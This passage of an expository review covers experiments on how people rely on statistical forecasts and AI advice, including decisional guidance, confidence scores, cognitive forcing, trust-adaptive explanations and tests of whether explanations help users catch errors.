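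One group worked without support. For a second group, the program blocked small adjustments, with the limit set at 31 units for products with steady sales and 51 for products with more erratic sales. A third group received guidance only when they were about to depart from the recommended practice. If they tried to change a forecast in a month without a promotion, they saw a warning that this would probably reduce accuracy. If they left a forecast alone in a promotion month, they saw advice to consider changing it. They could override either message by pressing a button.

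The share of forecasts that people ended up changing follows from the percentages that Goodwin and colleagues report for each step.

| Type of month | No support | Restrictiveness | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.2% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Rumour | 51.0% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| Promotion | 76.0% | 61.4% | 88.4% |

Restrictiveness made people change fewer forecasts of every kind, including those that needed changing. Guidance led people to change fewer forecasts in ordinary and rumour months and more in promotion months, as its designers intended. If keeping the statistical forecast counts as right in ordinary months and wrong in promotion months, discernment was 0.55 without support, 0.47 with restrictiveness and 0.72 with guidance.

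Accuracy tells a different story. The next table gives the average percentage error, measured against the underlying sales pattern without its random noise.

| Type of month | Statistical forecast alone | No support | Restrictiveness | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6 | 22.9 | 24.7 | 22.8 |
| Rumour | 22.4 | 26.3 | 33.5 | 25.4 |
| Promotion | 30.2 | 22.7 | 28.9 | 23.5 |
| All months | 22.4 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 23.4 |

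Goodwin and colleagues tested accuracy against the underlying pattern in sales, since nobody could have forecast the noise. On that measure, restrictiveness made forecasts significantly worse than no support, and guidance made no significant difference. Measured against actual sales, the error was 22.4% for the guidance group and 25.1% for the group without support. Guidance helped people decide *whether* to adjust, but it did not make their forecasts reliably more accurate.

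The advice itself was sound. Suppose a forecaster had kept the statistical figure in all 32 months without a promotion and had adjusted for promotions as well as the unsupported group did. Her average error would have been

(25 × 19.6 + 7 × 22.4 + 9 × 22.7) / 41 ≈ 20.8%

That is 2.6 points better than the guidance group's result. The group missed this gain largely because they ignored the messages. When warned against a change, they made it anyway 77% of the time in ordinary months and 78% in rumour months. Only 18% of these changes in ordinary months improved the forecast. They were more willing to adjust for a promotion when told to, but did so only 48% of the time. Of the adjustments they made after a prompt, 61% improved the forecast, compared with 80% of those they made unprompted. The message told them that sales would probably rise but not by how much.

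Restrictiveness, by contrast, failed because people who were blocked from making a small change often made a larger one instead. In rumour months they did this two times out of three, and 79% of the enlarged changes failed to improve the forecast. The average adjustment in this group was 31% of the statistical forecast, compared with 23% without support and 17% with guidance.

Neither feature saved time, and neither group learned to follow the recommended practice faster than the group without support. Users also disliked the guidance. When asked whether forecasters in companies would find the system acceptable, they gave it 2.85 out of 5, while the restrictive version scored 3.35. Goodwin and colleagues had expected the restrictive version to be less acceptable because it stopped people from doing what they wanted.

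They suggest three reasons why people ignored good guidance. Nobody had asked for it, it arrived after the user had made up her mind, and a terse warning may have been less persuasive than a colourful rumour about next month's weather. The experiment can't distinguish between these reasons. Rumours don't always mislead people, though. Feddersen describes a 1998 experiment in which business students made good use of correct rumours and quickly spotted false ones. The timing of guidance may be easier to fix. *Providing Decisional Guidance for Multicriteria Decision Making in Groups* reports a preliminary experiment in which groups benefited from explanations given at natural breaks in their work, when people may be more receptive.

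Informative guidance can lose some of its effect when forecasters see other material alongside it. Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal ran two experiments in which forecasters saw the average effect of past promotions, which is a good starting point for estimating the effect of the next one. The forecasters also saw other figures and comments, which drew them away from the average. A designer who adds more material to the screen may therefore reduce the influence of the most useful number.

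Guidance had better results in a later experiment. *GUIDED JUDGEMENT FOR DEMAND FORECASTING IN THE PRESENCE OF SALES PROMOTIONS* (Arvan, 2019) found that interval guidance and adaptive guidance made forecasts more accurate, with neither significantly better than the other. The benefit was significant only in the most complex setting, where people had to deal with promotions and noisy sales. In that setting, receiving both types also helped more than receiving one. Together with the weak results of prompted adjustments in the 2011 experiment, this suggests that forecasters may need help mainly with working out how large a change to make, which is the hard part of the task.

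### Telling users how reliable the advice is

Guidance can also describe the adviser. Hardin, Looney and Moody (2017), in *Assessing the Credibility of Decisional Guidance Delivered by Information Systems*, ran two studies in which people made a series of risky choices. Some received guidance that favoured taking risks, and others received cautious guidance. Both kinds influenced what people chose, but less so when there were indicators that the guidance had low credibility.

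This behaviour is sensible, but it doesn't necessarily improve judgement. Hardin and colleagues note that credibility indicators can make users rely more or less on guidance whether it is beneficial or harmful. An indicator improves users' discernment only if low ratings tend to go with bad guidance. A standing disclaimer that "the AI may be wrong" has the same limitation, since a warning on every forecast doesn't help the analyst tell which ones to doubt. The two studies also found unexpected differences in risk-taking between experienced and inexperienced participants, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use only students.

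A confidence score for each answer can do more. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) reports a series of experiments with such scores. Laypeople chose between two answers to school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses based on patients' written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. The AI's stated confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 95%. In one version, its confidence matched its accuracy, so answers with 80% confidence were correct 80% of the time.

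Laypeople alone were right on 67% of the science questions. One who accepted every answer from the AI would be right 72.5% of the time on average in this design. With a score for each answer, she can instead follow the AI when its confidence exceeds 67% and otherwise keep her own answer. About 62% of the answers pass this test, with an average confidence of 81%, which gives

accuracy = 0.62 × 0.81 + 0.38 × 0.67 ≈ 76%

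She gains a little over three points because she can now tell stronger advice from weaker. This is what a careful user could achieve with the scores, not what participants did.

The gain depends on the scores being honest. Srinivasan and Thomason also built an overconfident AI, whose true chance of being right was lower than its stated confidence. On average, by their formula,

true accuracy = (50% + 2 × stated confidence) / 3

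The AI was therefore right 70% of the time when it stated 80%, and about 63% of the time when it stated 70%. A layperson who applied the same sensible rule would follow the AI at a stated 70%, even though her own answers were more often right. She would over-rely on the AI because it overstated its accuracy, not because she failed to think.

### Making users stop and think

Another approach tries to make users think about the information they already have, without giving them more. It uses cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that interrupt quick acceptance of advice, such as a compulsory wait. Buçinca and colleagues reported in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

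Asking people to answer before they see the advice is one of the simplest forcing steps, and it gives them their own judgement to compare with the AI's. It doesn't remove over-reliance, since all of Srinivasan and Thomason's participants answered first and doctors with high trust in the AI still accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses. Their experiments had no comparison group that skipped this step, so they can't show how much it helped. For sales forecasts, Goodwin and colleagues proposed testing a stricter version, in which managers make their adjustments before seeing the statistical forecast and can't change them afterwards.

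Srinivasan and Thomason tested the effect of a delay. When laypeople reported high trust, the program showed them the AI's answer, asked them to consider it carefully and made them wait ten seconds before deciding. This reduced over-reliance and the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance, so it improved discernment. When users reported low trust, the program instead told them for ten seconds that the AI was thinking, and then showed its answer. This delay had little benefit. People may benefit from a pause only when they have something to think about, but the two delays were used at different levels of trust, which could also explain the difference. The thinking message also had an ethical drawback, because the AI did no additional thinking.

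Another way to make people put in effort is to leave gaps in the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two experiments, one on finding shortest paths (264 participants) and one on correcting text (210). Partial explanations reduced over-reliance in both, but full explanations reduced it more. On these tasks, at least, any benefit from filling in the gaps did not make up for the missing information. Partial explanations might compare better when the full version is long or hard to verify.

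The lower over-reliance may not mean that people judged the suggestions better, since they may also have rejected more of the right ones. Explanations in these experiments also benefited people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking, more than others. A feature that depends on users' willingness to think may be least helpful to those who most readily accept the system's suggestions.

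### Matching the support to the user's trust

A pause or an extra explanation takes time on every question, even when the user would have decided well without it. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to give support only when people were likely to need it. After each problem, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. These ratings predicted how they then used the AI's advice. Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% otherwise.

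If trust was below 5, the program added three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer and made users wait 15 seconds before deciding. If trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For each setting, the researchers recruited 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per condition.

As intended, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13–31% when trust was low, and counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23% when trust was high. Each also lowered the sum of the under-reliance and over-reliance rates, so neither simply replaced one kind of error with the other. Using both in the same session worked better than using either alone.

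The same texts were much less useful when they appeared on every question. Constantly showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, and it increased under-reliance among laypeople with a well-calibrated AI when their trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see explanations also see many misleading ones and stop believing any of them. In the other settings, constant explanations seem to have encouraged over-reliance among users who already trusted the AI. Whether an explanation helps may depend as much on the reader's trust as on the text.

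A final experiment replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. The model answered each science question ten times, and the program used the majority answer as the prediction and the size of the majority as the confidence. Sixty laypeople took part, half of them with trust-adaptive support. The table covers cases where the user and the model initially disagreed.

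| Measure | User's trust | No support | Adaptive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance | Low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance | High | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of both error rates | Low or high | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Correct decisions | Low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Discernment nearly doubled, from about 0.17 to 0.32, but was still far from reliable. Part of the improvement may have come from a design feature that the simulated versions lacked. The program could show a counter-explanation only if at least one of the model's ten attempts had reached the other answer. A counter-explanation therefore indicated that the model's attempts had produced different answers, and users could have picked up on this without weighing the argument.

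There are two other reasons to be careful with these results. First, the researchers assigned people to conditions at random but could not control their trust. An explanation on one question can change a user's trust on the next, so the low-trust moments in different conditions may come from different people or follow different experiences. Comparing all the disagreements in each condition largely avoids this problem, and in that comparison the adaptive support still helped in almost every case, though by less. Second, the compulsory wait came together with the supporting explanation and may account for some of the explanation's effect.

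A working system would also need a way to measure how much its user trusts it. Participants rated their trust 30 times in a session, which few people would tolerate at work. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of estimating trust from the interaction itself, using information such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the reported ratings, and none of the methods was good at detecting the moments of very low or very high trust that the approach depends on.

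This is even harder in forecasting. The participants found out after every question whether the AI had been right, so they could adjust their trust accordingly. The analyst won't know for a year, and until then her trust may depend on how well the rationale reads or whether the forecast agrees with her own view. Srinivasan and Thomason also acknowledge that a fixed threshold can prompt intervention when none is needed, because high trust is not a problem if the AI is much more accurate than its user. If the analyst has good grounds for trusting a system, showing her reasons for doubt whenever her trust passes 8 could lead her to reject good forecasts.

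## Experiments with explanations of numerical forecasts

Guidance on adjustments helps a forecaster decide when to change a forecast, while an explanation deals with the forecast itself. Researchers first tested the effects of explanations with expert systems. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) showed twenty practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated auditing system, with trace, justification and strategic explanations. The explanations made the conclusions more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. In *The Differential Use and Effect of Knowledge-Based System Explanations in Novice and Expert Judgment Decisions*, Arnold and colleagues (2006) found that insolvency professionals followed a system's recommendations more closely when it offered explanations. Novices made more use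 of explanations that prepared them for the task than experts did, while experts mostly used those that explained the conclusion afterwards.

These results are about acceptance, and they may not carry over to forecasts. An auditor can compare an expert system's reasons with what she knows about auditing, but a statistical formula contains no causes, so a designer who wants to justify its output has to find causes elsewhere.

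### Getting people to leave good forecasts alone

Forecasting researchers became interested in explanations partly because people kept changing good forecasts, even when it cost them money. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence (2008), in *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts*, describe two experiments that Lim and O'Connor published in 1995. Graduate students played a marketing manager who received a good statistical forecast each period and earned money for accuracy. The screen showed what they had earned so far and what they would have earned by leaving every forecast alone. They still changed a large share of the forecasts and earned less as a result. In the second experiment, Lim and O'Connor made the forecast artificially good by averaging it with the actual outcome, which halves every error:

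(forecast + outcome) / 2 − outcome = (forecast − outcome) / 2

The students changed fewer of these forecasts, but their final versions were still less accurate than the ones they had received.

One possible reason is that people know the grounds for their own estimate but not for someone else's. If so, an explanation should help. Lawrence, Davies and colleagues tested this in 2001 with two types of explanation. Technical explanations gave the forecasting method and the reasons for choosing it, and managerial ones described what the forecast meant for the series being forecast. According to Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence, both types made people more willing to accept the forecasts and more confident.

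Like explanations, involving users in making a forecast can raise their acceptance of it, but this can happen without the forecast getting any better. In a 2002 experiment by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes, users who chose the forecasting method and its settings themselves later changed 16% of the forecasts, while users who left these choices to the software changed 37%. *The Design Features of Forecasting Support Systems and their Effectiveness* (Fildes, Goodwin and Lawrence, 2003) cites the same experiment as evidence that users often choose the method badly.

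### Length and confidence

Gönül and colleagues ran the most detailed early experiment on how to word an explanation, using booklets that attributed movements in artificial share prices to invented news. They expected long explanations to persuade people more than short ones, and confident explanations more than tentative ones. The participants were 116 third-year business students in Ankara, who received extra course credit. Each student saw 30 price series, each with a point forecast for the following week and a 95% interval, and could change either the forecast or the interval.

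Short explanations were one or one and a half lines long, and long ones were four or five. Confident versions used words such as "definitely" and "surely", while tentative ones used "probably" and "possibly". In the short, confident version of one explanation, a government subsidy was "certainly responsible" for the rise, and a drop would follow. In the tentative version, the subsidy "may have led to" the rise. The longer versions also included when the government had announced the subsidy and that the rise was visible in the chart.

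| Explanation | Point forecasts changed | Intervals changed | Average change in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, tentative | 42.0% | 50.7% | 15.9% |
| Short, confident | 42.3% | 57.1% | 16.0% |
| Long, tentative | 44.7% | 56.3% | 16.9% |
| Long, confident | 41.3% | 54.2% | 13.7% |

The results supported neither hypothesis. The length and confidence of the explanation did not significantly affect how often or by how much students changed point forecasts. For interval forecasts, the two features interacted. Students changed the intervals more often when a short explanation was worded confidently (57.1% against 50.7%), but slightly less often when a long one was (54.2% against 56.3%). Gönül and colleagues call these effects quite small.

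The abstract gives a stronger impression by stating that strongly confident and long explanations were more effective in getting participants to accept interval forecasts. Students who read such explanations did make the smallest changes to the width of the intervals, but students left intervals unchanged most often when the explanation was short and tentative. Two years later, Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence summarised the experiment as showing that long, confident explanations were more persuasive, without mentioning that the effect was limited to intervals.

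Even the interaction is uncertain, for a statistical reason. The analysis treated the 3,480 decisions about intervals as independent, although they came from only 116 people. Some students like to change things and others don't, so thirty decisions by one student carry less information than thirty decisions by thirty students. If *ρ* is the correlation between two decisions by the same student, the variance of a group's average grows by a factor of

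1 + (30 − 1) × *ρ*

The published test statistic for the interaction in how often students changed intervals was 6.42, above the roughly 3.9 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. A correlation of only 0.03 gives a factor of 1.87, which reduces the statistic to about 3.4. A correlation of 0.1, which would not be surprising, reduces it to about 1.6.

In three of the four groups, the reported number of forecasts also doesn't match the group's size. Each student made 30 forecasts, so the 28 students in the group with long, confident explanations should have made 840, but the results list 900. The four totals add up to the right number for 116 students, so the error may only be in the list of group sizes. If the results are instead listed under the wrong groups, the conclusions about length and confidence would change.

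Because every student received explanations, the experiment can't show whether having an explanation changed anything. The instructions also told students to read each explanation carefully and think about it. Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that length and tone matter less to people who do that, so this was a fairly weak test of whether they persuade. A manager who skims thirty forecasts before a meeting might react differently. The experiment didn't test overload either, since a business student can probably take in five lines of plain text.

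### Helpful explanations or good forecasts

Gönül and colleagues found a much stronger pattern in students' opinions of the explanations. In one section of the course, 47 students rated each explanation on a seven-point scale from "very misleading" to "very helpful". The researchers grouped these ratings into three levels.

| Measure | Misleading | No real value | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecasts changed | 54.8% | 41.3% | 26.9% |
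| Intervals changed | 63.0% | 50.8% | 41.1% |
| Average change in point forecast | 8.0% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Average error of final point forecast | 26.6% | 19.8% | 16.0% |
| Final intervals that contained the outcome | 71.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |

Students changed point forecasts half as often when they found the explanation helpful, and their final forecasts were much more accurate. Gönül and colleagues concluded that designers should care more about an explanation's information value than its length or tone. This seems reasonable, but the researchers did not assign students to helpful or misleading explanations. Some students may have agreed with the forecast after looking at the chart, and for that reason both left it unchanged and called the explanation helpful.

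The figures suggest that something like this happened. Changing a forecast can alter its error by no more than the size of the change. When students rated an explanation misleading, the original forecasts must therefore have had an average error of at least about 26.6 − 8.0 = 18.6%. When they rated it helpful, the average error was at most about 16.0 + 3.1 = 19.1%. (These bounds are rough because the changes are percentages of the forecast and the errors are percentages of the outcome.) The original forecasts could have been equally accurate in both cases only if nearly every change after a "misleading" rating moved the forecast away from the outcome, and nearly every change after a "helpful" rating moved it towards the outcome without overshooting.

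It is much more likely that the forecasts with "helpful" explanations were better to begin with. Some series were three times as noisy as others, and a forecast for a less noisy series is easier to agree with and more likely to be accurate. Since the causes in the explanations were invented, students may have judged the forecast by the chart and called the explanation helpful because they agreed with the forecast.

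This would also explain the reported results of an earlier experiment. Goodwin and Fildes (1999), in *Judgmental forecasts of time series affected by special events*, gave people sales histories that promotions occasionally disrupted. They varied how complex the underlying pattern was, how noisy the sales were, how visible and informative the cue about the promotion was, and whether and how people saw a statistical forecast. The forecast helped under some conditions, but people used it poorly. They changed it when it was highly reliable and ignored it when it would have been the ideal starting point for estimating a promotion's effect.

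One group in this experiment also received short explanations of the statistical forecast. Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, report that explaining the forecast helped when the series had a simple pattern. When sales rise steadily, a reader who is told that the forecast continues the trend can check this by holding a ruler to the chart, but she can't easily check a forecast for a pattern with several overlapping cycles. However, Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence describe the effect of the same explanations as minimal, so the result offers at most weak support for the idea that explanations help when people can check them.

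### Who the forecast seems to come from

Naming a forecast's source is about the shortest explanation possible, but it can greatly affect how much people use the forecast. Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues had participants forecast share prices, then gave two groups the same point and interval forecasts as advice. One group believed the advice came from a human expert, the other from a statistical method. The advice made both groups' point forecasts more accurate and their intervals more realistic, but the group that thought it was statistical discounted it much more heavily.

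In a second study, participants received advice from two sources at once. The advice had the same influence whether both sources appeared to be experts or both appeared to be statistical methods. But when one appeared to be an expert and the other a statistical method, participants paid much more attention to the expert. The preference for human advice may therefore depend partly on whether a human alternative is available, which matters for a company where people receive the software's forecast and the sales director's together.

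Being told that an expert has checked a forecast also affects how people use it. Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence showed 86 business students 18 price series with identical forecasts. One group read that the forecasts came unadjusted from "state of the art" software, and the other read that an expert had reviewed and adjusted them. Students changed the forecast intervals less when they believed an expert had already adjusted them. In a second study, explaining the adjustments and showing the original figures both influenced how often and how far people changed the forecasts again.

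These experiments are clearer evidence of persuasion than the one on length and confidence. The forecasts were the same in both groups, so a label could not help anyone tell a good forecast from a bad one and could only make people more or less willing to accept all of them. The label persuades people even when no expert has reviewed the forecast. In real organisations, though, an expert's review may be a useful sign of quality, and responding to it is not necessarily foolish.

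A justification that sounds like it came from a knowledgeable colleague might benefit from the same preference. But Gönül and colleagues cite research by Wærn and Ramberg in which people trusted humans more than computers on easy tasks, but seemed to trust computers more on hard tasks that they rarely got right themselves.

Labels and wording seem to affect intervals more than point forecasts. Both experiments by Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence found effects on intervals, and the one on length and confidence found none on point forecasts. This is possibly because a reader can compare a point forecast with the line on a chart but has little idea how wide a 95% interval should be, so she may rely more on how sure the adviser sounds. If this is right, the analyst with her 10% forecast may be in a similar position, since a chart of past test scores doesn't show what a 10% chance looks like either.

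### Showing the model's parts

Instead of writing reasons for a forecast, a designer can show how the model builds it. This suits sales forecasts because many models add up parts that people recognise. Feddersen used Prophet, a forecasting program whose predictions have the form

forecast = general level + yearly pattern + weekly pattern + effect of events

The interface let users point at a day and see the parts. For 30 May 2016, for example, the general level of sales for one product was 72 units. The model subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because it was a Monday, and added 43.1 because it was Memorial Day:

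72 − 28.4 − 16.5 + 43.1 ≈ 70

A display like this could keep people from counting the same influence twice, a risk that Fildes and colleagues point out. A manager who sees that the forecast already includes 43.1 units for Memorial Day has less reason to raise it for the holiday, though she can't tell from the sum whether 43.1 is the right number.

Feddersen compared three versions of the software. The first showed only the forecast. The second also showed its parts, but users could only change the final daily figures. In the third, users could also change the parts, for example by dragging the Monday effect up or down. About 75 online workers used each version. Most worked in management or sales, or were students who wanted such jobs. Each reviewed 14-day forecasts for three food products and could earn up to a dollar per product by improving on the model.

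In the table, the amount of change is the sum of a user's changes divided by the sum of the model's errors. A value of 0.25 means the changes were a quarter as large as those needed to make the forecast perfect, whether or not they went in the right direction. Relative error is the user's error divided by the model's, so values above 1 mean the changes made the forecast less accurate.

| Measure | Parts hidden | Parts shown | Parts shown and adjustable |
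|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Average amount of change | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Average relative error | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Standard deviation of relative error | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

Both versions that showed the parts led people to change the forecasts less overall, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three versions. On average, users of every version did 5–8% worse than the model, so they would have done better by accepting every forecast unchanged. The clearest benefit of showing the parts was consistency, since users of the second version had the fewest very bad results.

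With the adjustable version, by contrast, people left more forecasts alone, but the changes they did make tended to be larger. Dividing the average change by the share of forecasts changed gives about 0.52, compared with 0.44 when the parts were hidden and 0.32 when they were visible but not adjustable. Four of the five largest changes in the experiment came from the adjustable version, and in all four, people had altered the parts rather than single days. Dragging one point for Mondays moves every Monday in the forecast, so a small misjudgement can make the forecast much worse.

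People could sometimes recognise a bad forecast, apparently by looking at the sales chart. For one product, the model's forecast was visibly too low, and users improved it considerably. On average, users' changes improved forecasts only for products where Prophet did worse than a much simpler method, and made them much worse only where Prophet did significantly better than that method.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the differences between the versions. Workers chose which version to take part in, although the descriptions were identical. The version with hidden parts needed fewer instructions and so paid the most per hour, and Feddersen suspects that it attracted experienced workers who were more interested in the bonus. People using that version may also have changed more forecasts because there was little else to do. Participants also had no information that the model lacked,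 so almost any change was likely to make a forecast worse. A design that discourages all changes will therefore look good even if it doesn't help people understand anything.

### Overload and persuasion

Showing people the components of a forecast can make them more likely to leave it unchanged, either because the components persuade them or because they give up trying to follow the explanation. Readers who are persuaded need reasons for doubt, while those who are overloaded need less material or more time. The data should also look different in the two cases.

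| Measure | If the explanation persuades | If the explanation overloads |
|---|---|---|
| Following ordinary advice | Increases | May rise, fall or stay the same |
| Noticing a large error | Becomes rarer, because the output seems justified | Becomes rarer, because attention is elsewhere |
| Feeling of understanding | Usually increases | Usually decreases |
| Effect of more time or training | Small unless people use it to look for faults | Large |

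On this reading, Feddersen's results look more like overload. Users of the adjustable version said they understood the model significantly less well than the other two groups did, even though they had seen at least as much of how it worked. The group whose version hid the model's parts reported the greatest understanding. Users of the two more open versions mentioned confusion more often in their comments, and many saw the value of the tool but wanted more time, experience or explanation. If the explanations had persuaded users, those users would probably have been happier, rather than less happy, with their final forecasts than people who saw no explanation.

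Overload also limited what the experiment could test. Feddersen removed two tasks because about half of the ten pilot participants were confused at some point. For the first task, Feddersen had changed the recent sales of one product so that Mondays were 30% higher and Tuesdays 20% lower, without updating the model. Participants knew that something had happened on those days and had to find and correct the fault. In the second task, an imaginary colleague gave bad advice based on a gut feeling. These tasks would have shown most directly whether seeing the weekly pattern helps people catch a mistake in it.

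*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes. In several experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The models gave the same predictions but used either two or eight features of the apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms. Some participants could see how much weight the model gave each feature, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction.

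People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict, so the display did teach them how it worked. But they did not follow the model more closely when that would have helped. When the model made a large mistake, they were *less* able to notice and correct it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. Someone busy multiplying square metres by a price may not stop to ask whether the apartment is unusual. This explanation fits the results, because if the display had made the model more persuasive, people should also have followed its ordinary predictions more closely.

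This result counts against the hope that showing people how a model works will protect them from its errors. Understanding how a model calculates is a different skill from recognising when the calculation doesn't apply, and time spent on the first may leave less for the second. For example, redoing the two-points-a-month calculation might distract the analyst from asking whether the programming test has become harder since the last published score.

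Showing people how an algorithm works can also make them reject its forecast because the method looks too simple. In *The risk of algorithm transparency* (2022), Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues gave people identical advice from algorithms of different complexity, with or without showing how they worked. People used the advice much less when they thought the algorithm was simpler than the task required. When they thought it was too complex, showing them how it worked had no significant effect, even if they didn't fully understand it.

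Overload can't explain this result, since a simple method is easier to understand than a complex one. People seem to treat complexity as a sign of quality, much as they treat an expert's name. But complexity is an unreliable sign of quality in forecasting. In Feddersen's experiment, the simple method, which mostly averages recent sales, beat Prophet on some products. A designer who wanted users to accept forecasts would have an incentive to show them the more complex model, even if it was less accurate.

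## Experiments that vary how easily advice can be checked

Seeing how a model weighed a flat's features didn't help people notice when its price estimate was badly wrong. Other researchers have kept the kind of advice the same and varied how quickly the explanation lets people find an error. This is the most direct test of the idea that explanations help when they let people verify advice.

### Mazes with an easy or a laborious check

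Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five maze experiments with 731 online workers. Workers had to find the right exit from each maze out of four possible ones, and a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI was right 80% of the time, and people working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time, so workers had no obvious reason to defer to the AI. In the main version, the explanation was a line drawn through the maze from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully would find the error. Workers first practised alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. They got no such feedback during the test.

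The first experiment, with 340 people, used easy (10×10 squares), medium (25×25) and hard (50×50) mazes. Without an explanation, people followed wrong suggestions more often in medium mazes than in easy ones. Adding the line as an explanation made no difference in easy mazes, where solving the puzzle takes about as little effort as checking the answer. In hard mazes it clearly reduced over-reliance. The estimate for medium mazes also showed a reduction, but it was too uncertain to count as an effect. The line also made people more accurate in hard mazes, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. They found no sign that the benefit in hard mazes depended on how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

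Next, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the explanation harder to use without changing its content. Another 170 people received the AI's path as a list of directions beside the maze ("left, up, right, up"). To check it, they had to keep their place in both the list and the maze. In both medium and hard mazes, they followed wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the line, and about as often as people who had no explanation. If explanations worked mainly by making an AI look competent, people given a long, precise list should have followed wrong suggestions more often than people given no explanation, but they didn't. The comparison between the list and the line is weaker because the researchers reused the line group from the first experiment instead of recruiting both groups together.

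They also tried to make errors impossible to miss. For 16 people the line stopped when it hit a wall, and for 15 others it continued in blue. Nobody in the blue-line group followed a wrong suggestion. But the group was small, and if 18% of people would follow at least one wrong suggestion in this design, a group of 15 would still show none about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.18)¹⁵ ≈ 0.05

The blue line also has a practical problem. A program can colour the illegal part of a path only if it has detected that the path is illegal, and it could then search for a better path instead.

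In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned one cent for each hard maze they got right during half of the session and 50 cents during the other half. They followed wrong suggestions less often when the reward was higher, which fits the view that people weigh the effort of checking advice against its benefits.

The last experiment measured how much people would pay for the explanation. Five times, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and having the explanation as well for fewer credits. The smaller payment started at 50 credits and changed after each choice, to find the amount at which a person had no preference between the two options. People gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn line than for written directions, and about 17 more for a line in a medium maze than for one in an easy maze. At ten cents per 100 credits, the 19-credit difference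 was worth just under two cents per maze.

The order of these preferences is more trustworthy than the amounts. For someone who chose the explanation every time, the payment should have fallen almost to zero, but the published formula would have moved it from 50 to 25, then up to 37.5, and finally to about 33. If the software followed that formula, the amounts understate how much the explanation was worth to the users who most wanted it.

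### Written arguments

The drawn line is an unusually good explanation. A more typical one is a written argument, which Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested in an earlier experiment, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They noted that explanations had improved people's decisions only in studies where the AI alone did better than both people alone and people working with the AI, so they used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three sets of questions. People and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations did not increase this gain, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

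Vasconcelos and colleagues think the effort of checking the AI's advice can explain this. Some of the tasks asked whether a text was positive or negative, which people can easily judge without help. Others came from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and their explanations were logical arguments that may have been as hard to follow as the questions. This account is plausible, but Vasconcelos and colleagues offered it after the results were known. It also seems to imply that written arguments won't help much with LSAT questions.

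A more recent experiment found that they can. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave ten LSAT questions to 80 university students in four groups of 20. Every student saw answers from ChatGPT-5, six right and four wrong. One group saw only these answers. Another also saw an explanation by the same model, a third also saw a human expert's explanation taken from the materials of Bansal and colleagues, and the fourth also saw the probability the model gave to each possible answer. In the table, "recovery" means that a student rejected the AI's wrong answer and chose the correct one.

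| Shown with the AI's answer | Right advice followed | Recovery from wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the model's explanations were significantly more accurate than every other group, and were the only ones to do better than the AI's own 60%. The gain over seeing only the answer has two parts, weighted by how often the advice was right or wrong:

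0.6 × (89.2 − 62.5) + 0.4 × (47.5 − 27.5) ≈ 16 + 8 = 24 points

About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from students accepting more of the model's right answers, and a third from correcting more of its wrong ones. Persuasion alone could explain the increase in accepted right answers, but not the increase in corrected errors. Students who saw the model's explanations still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

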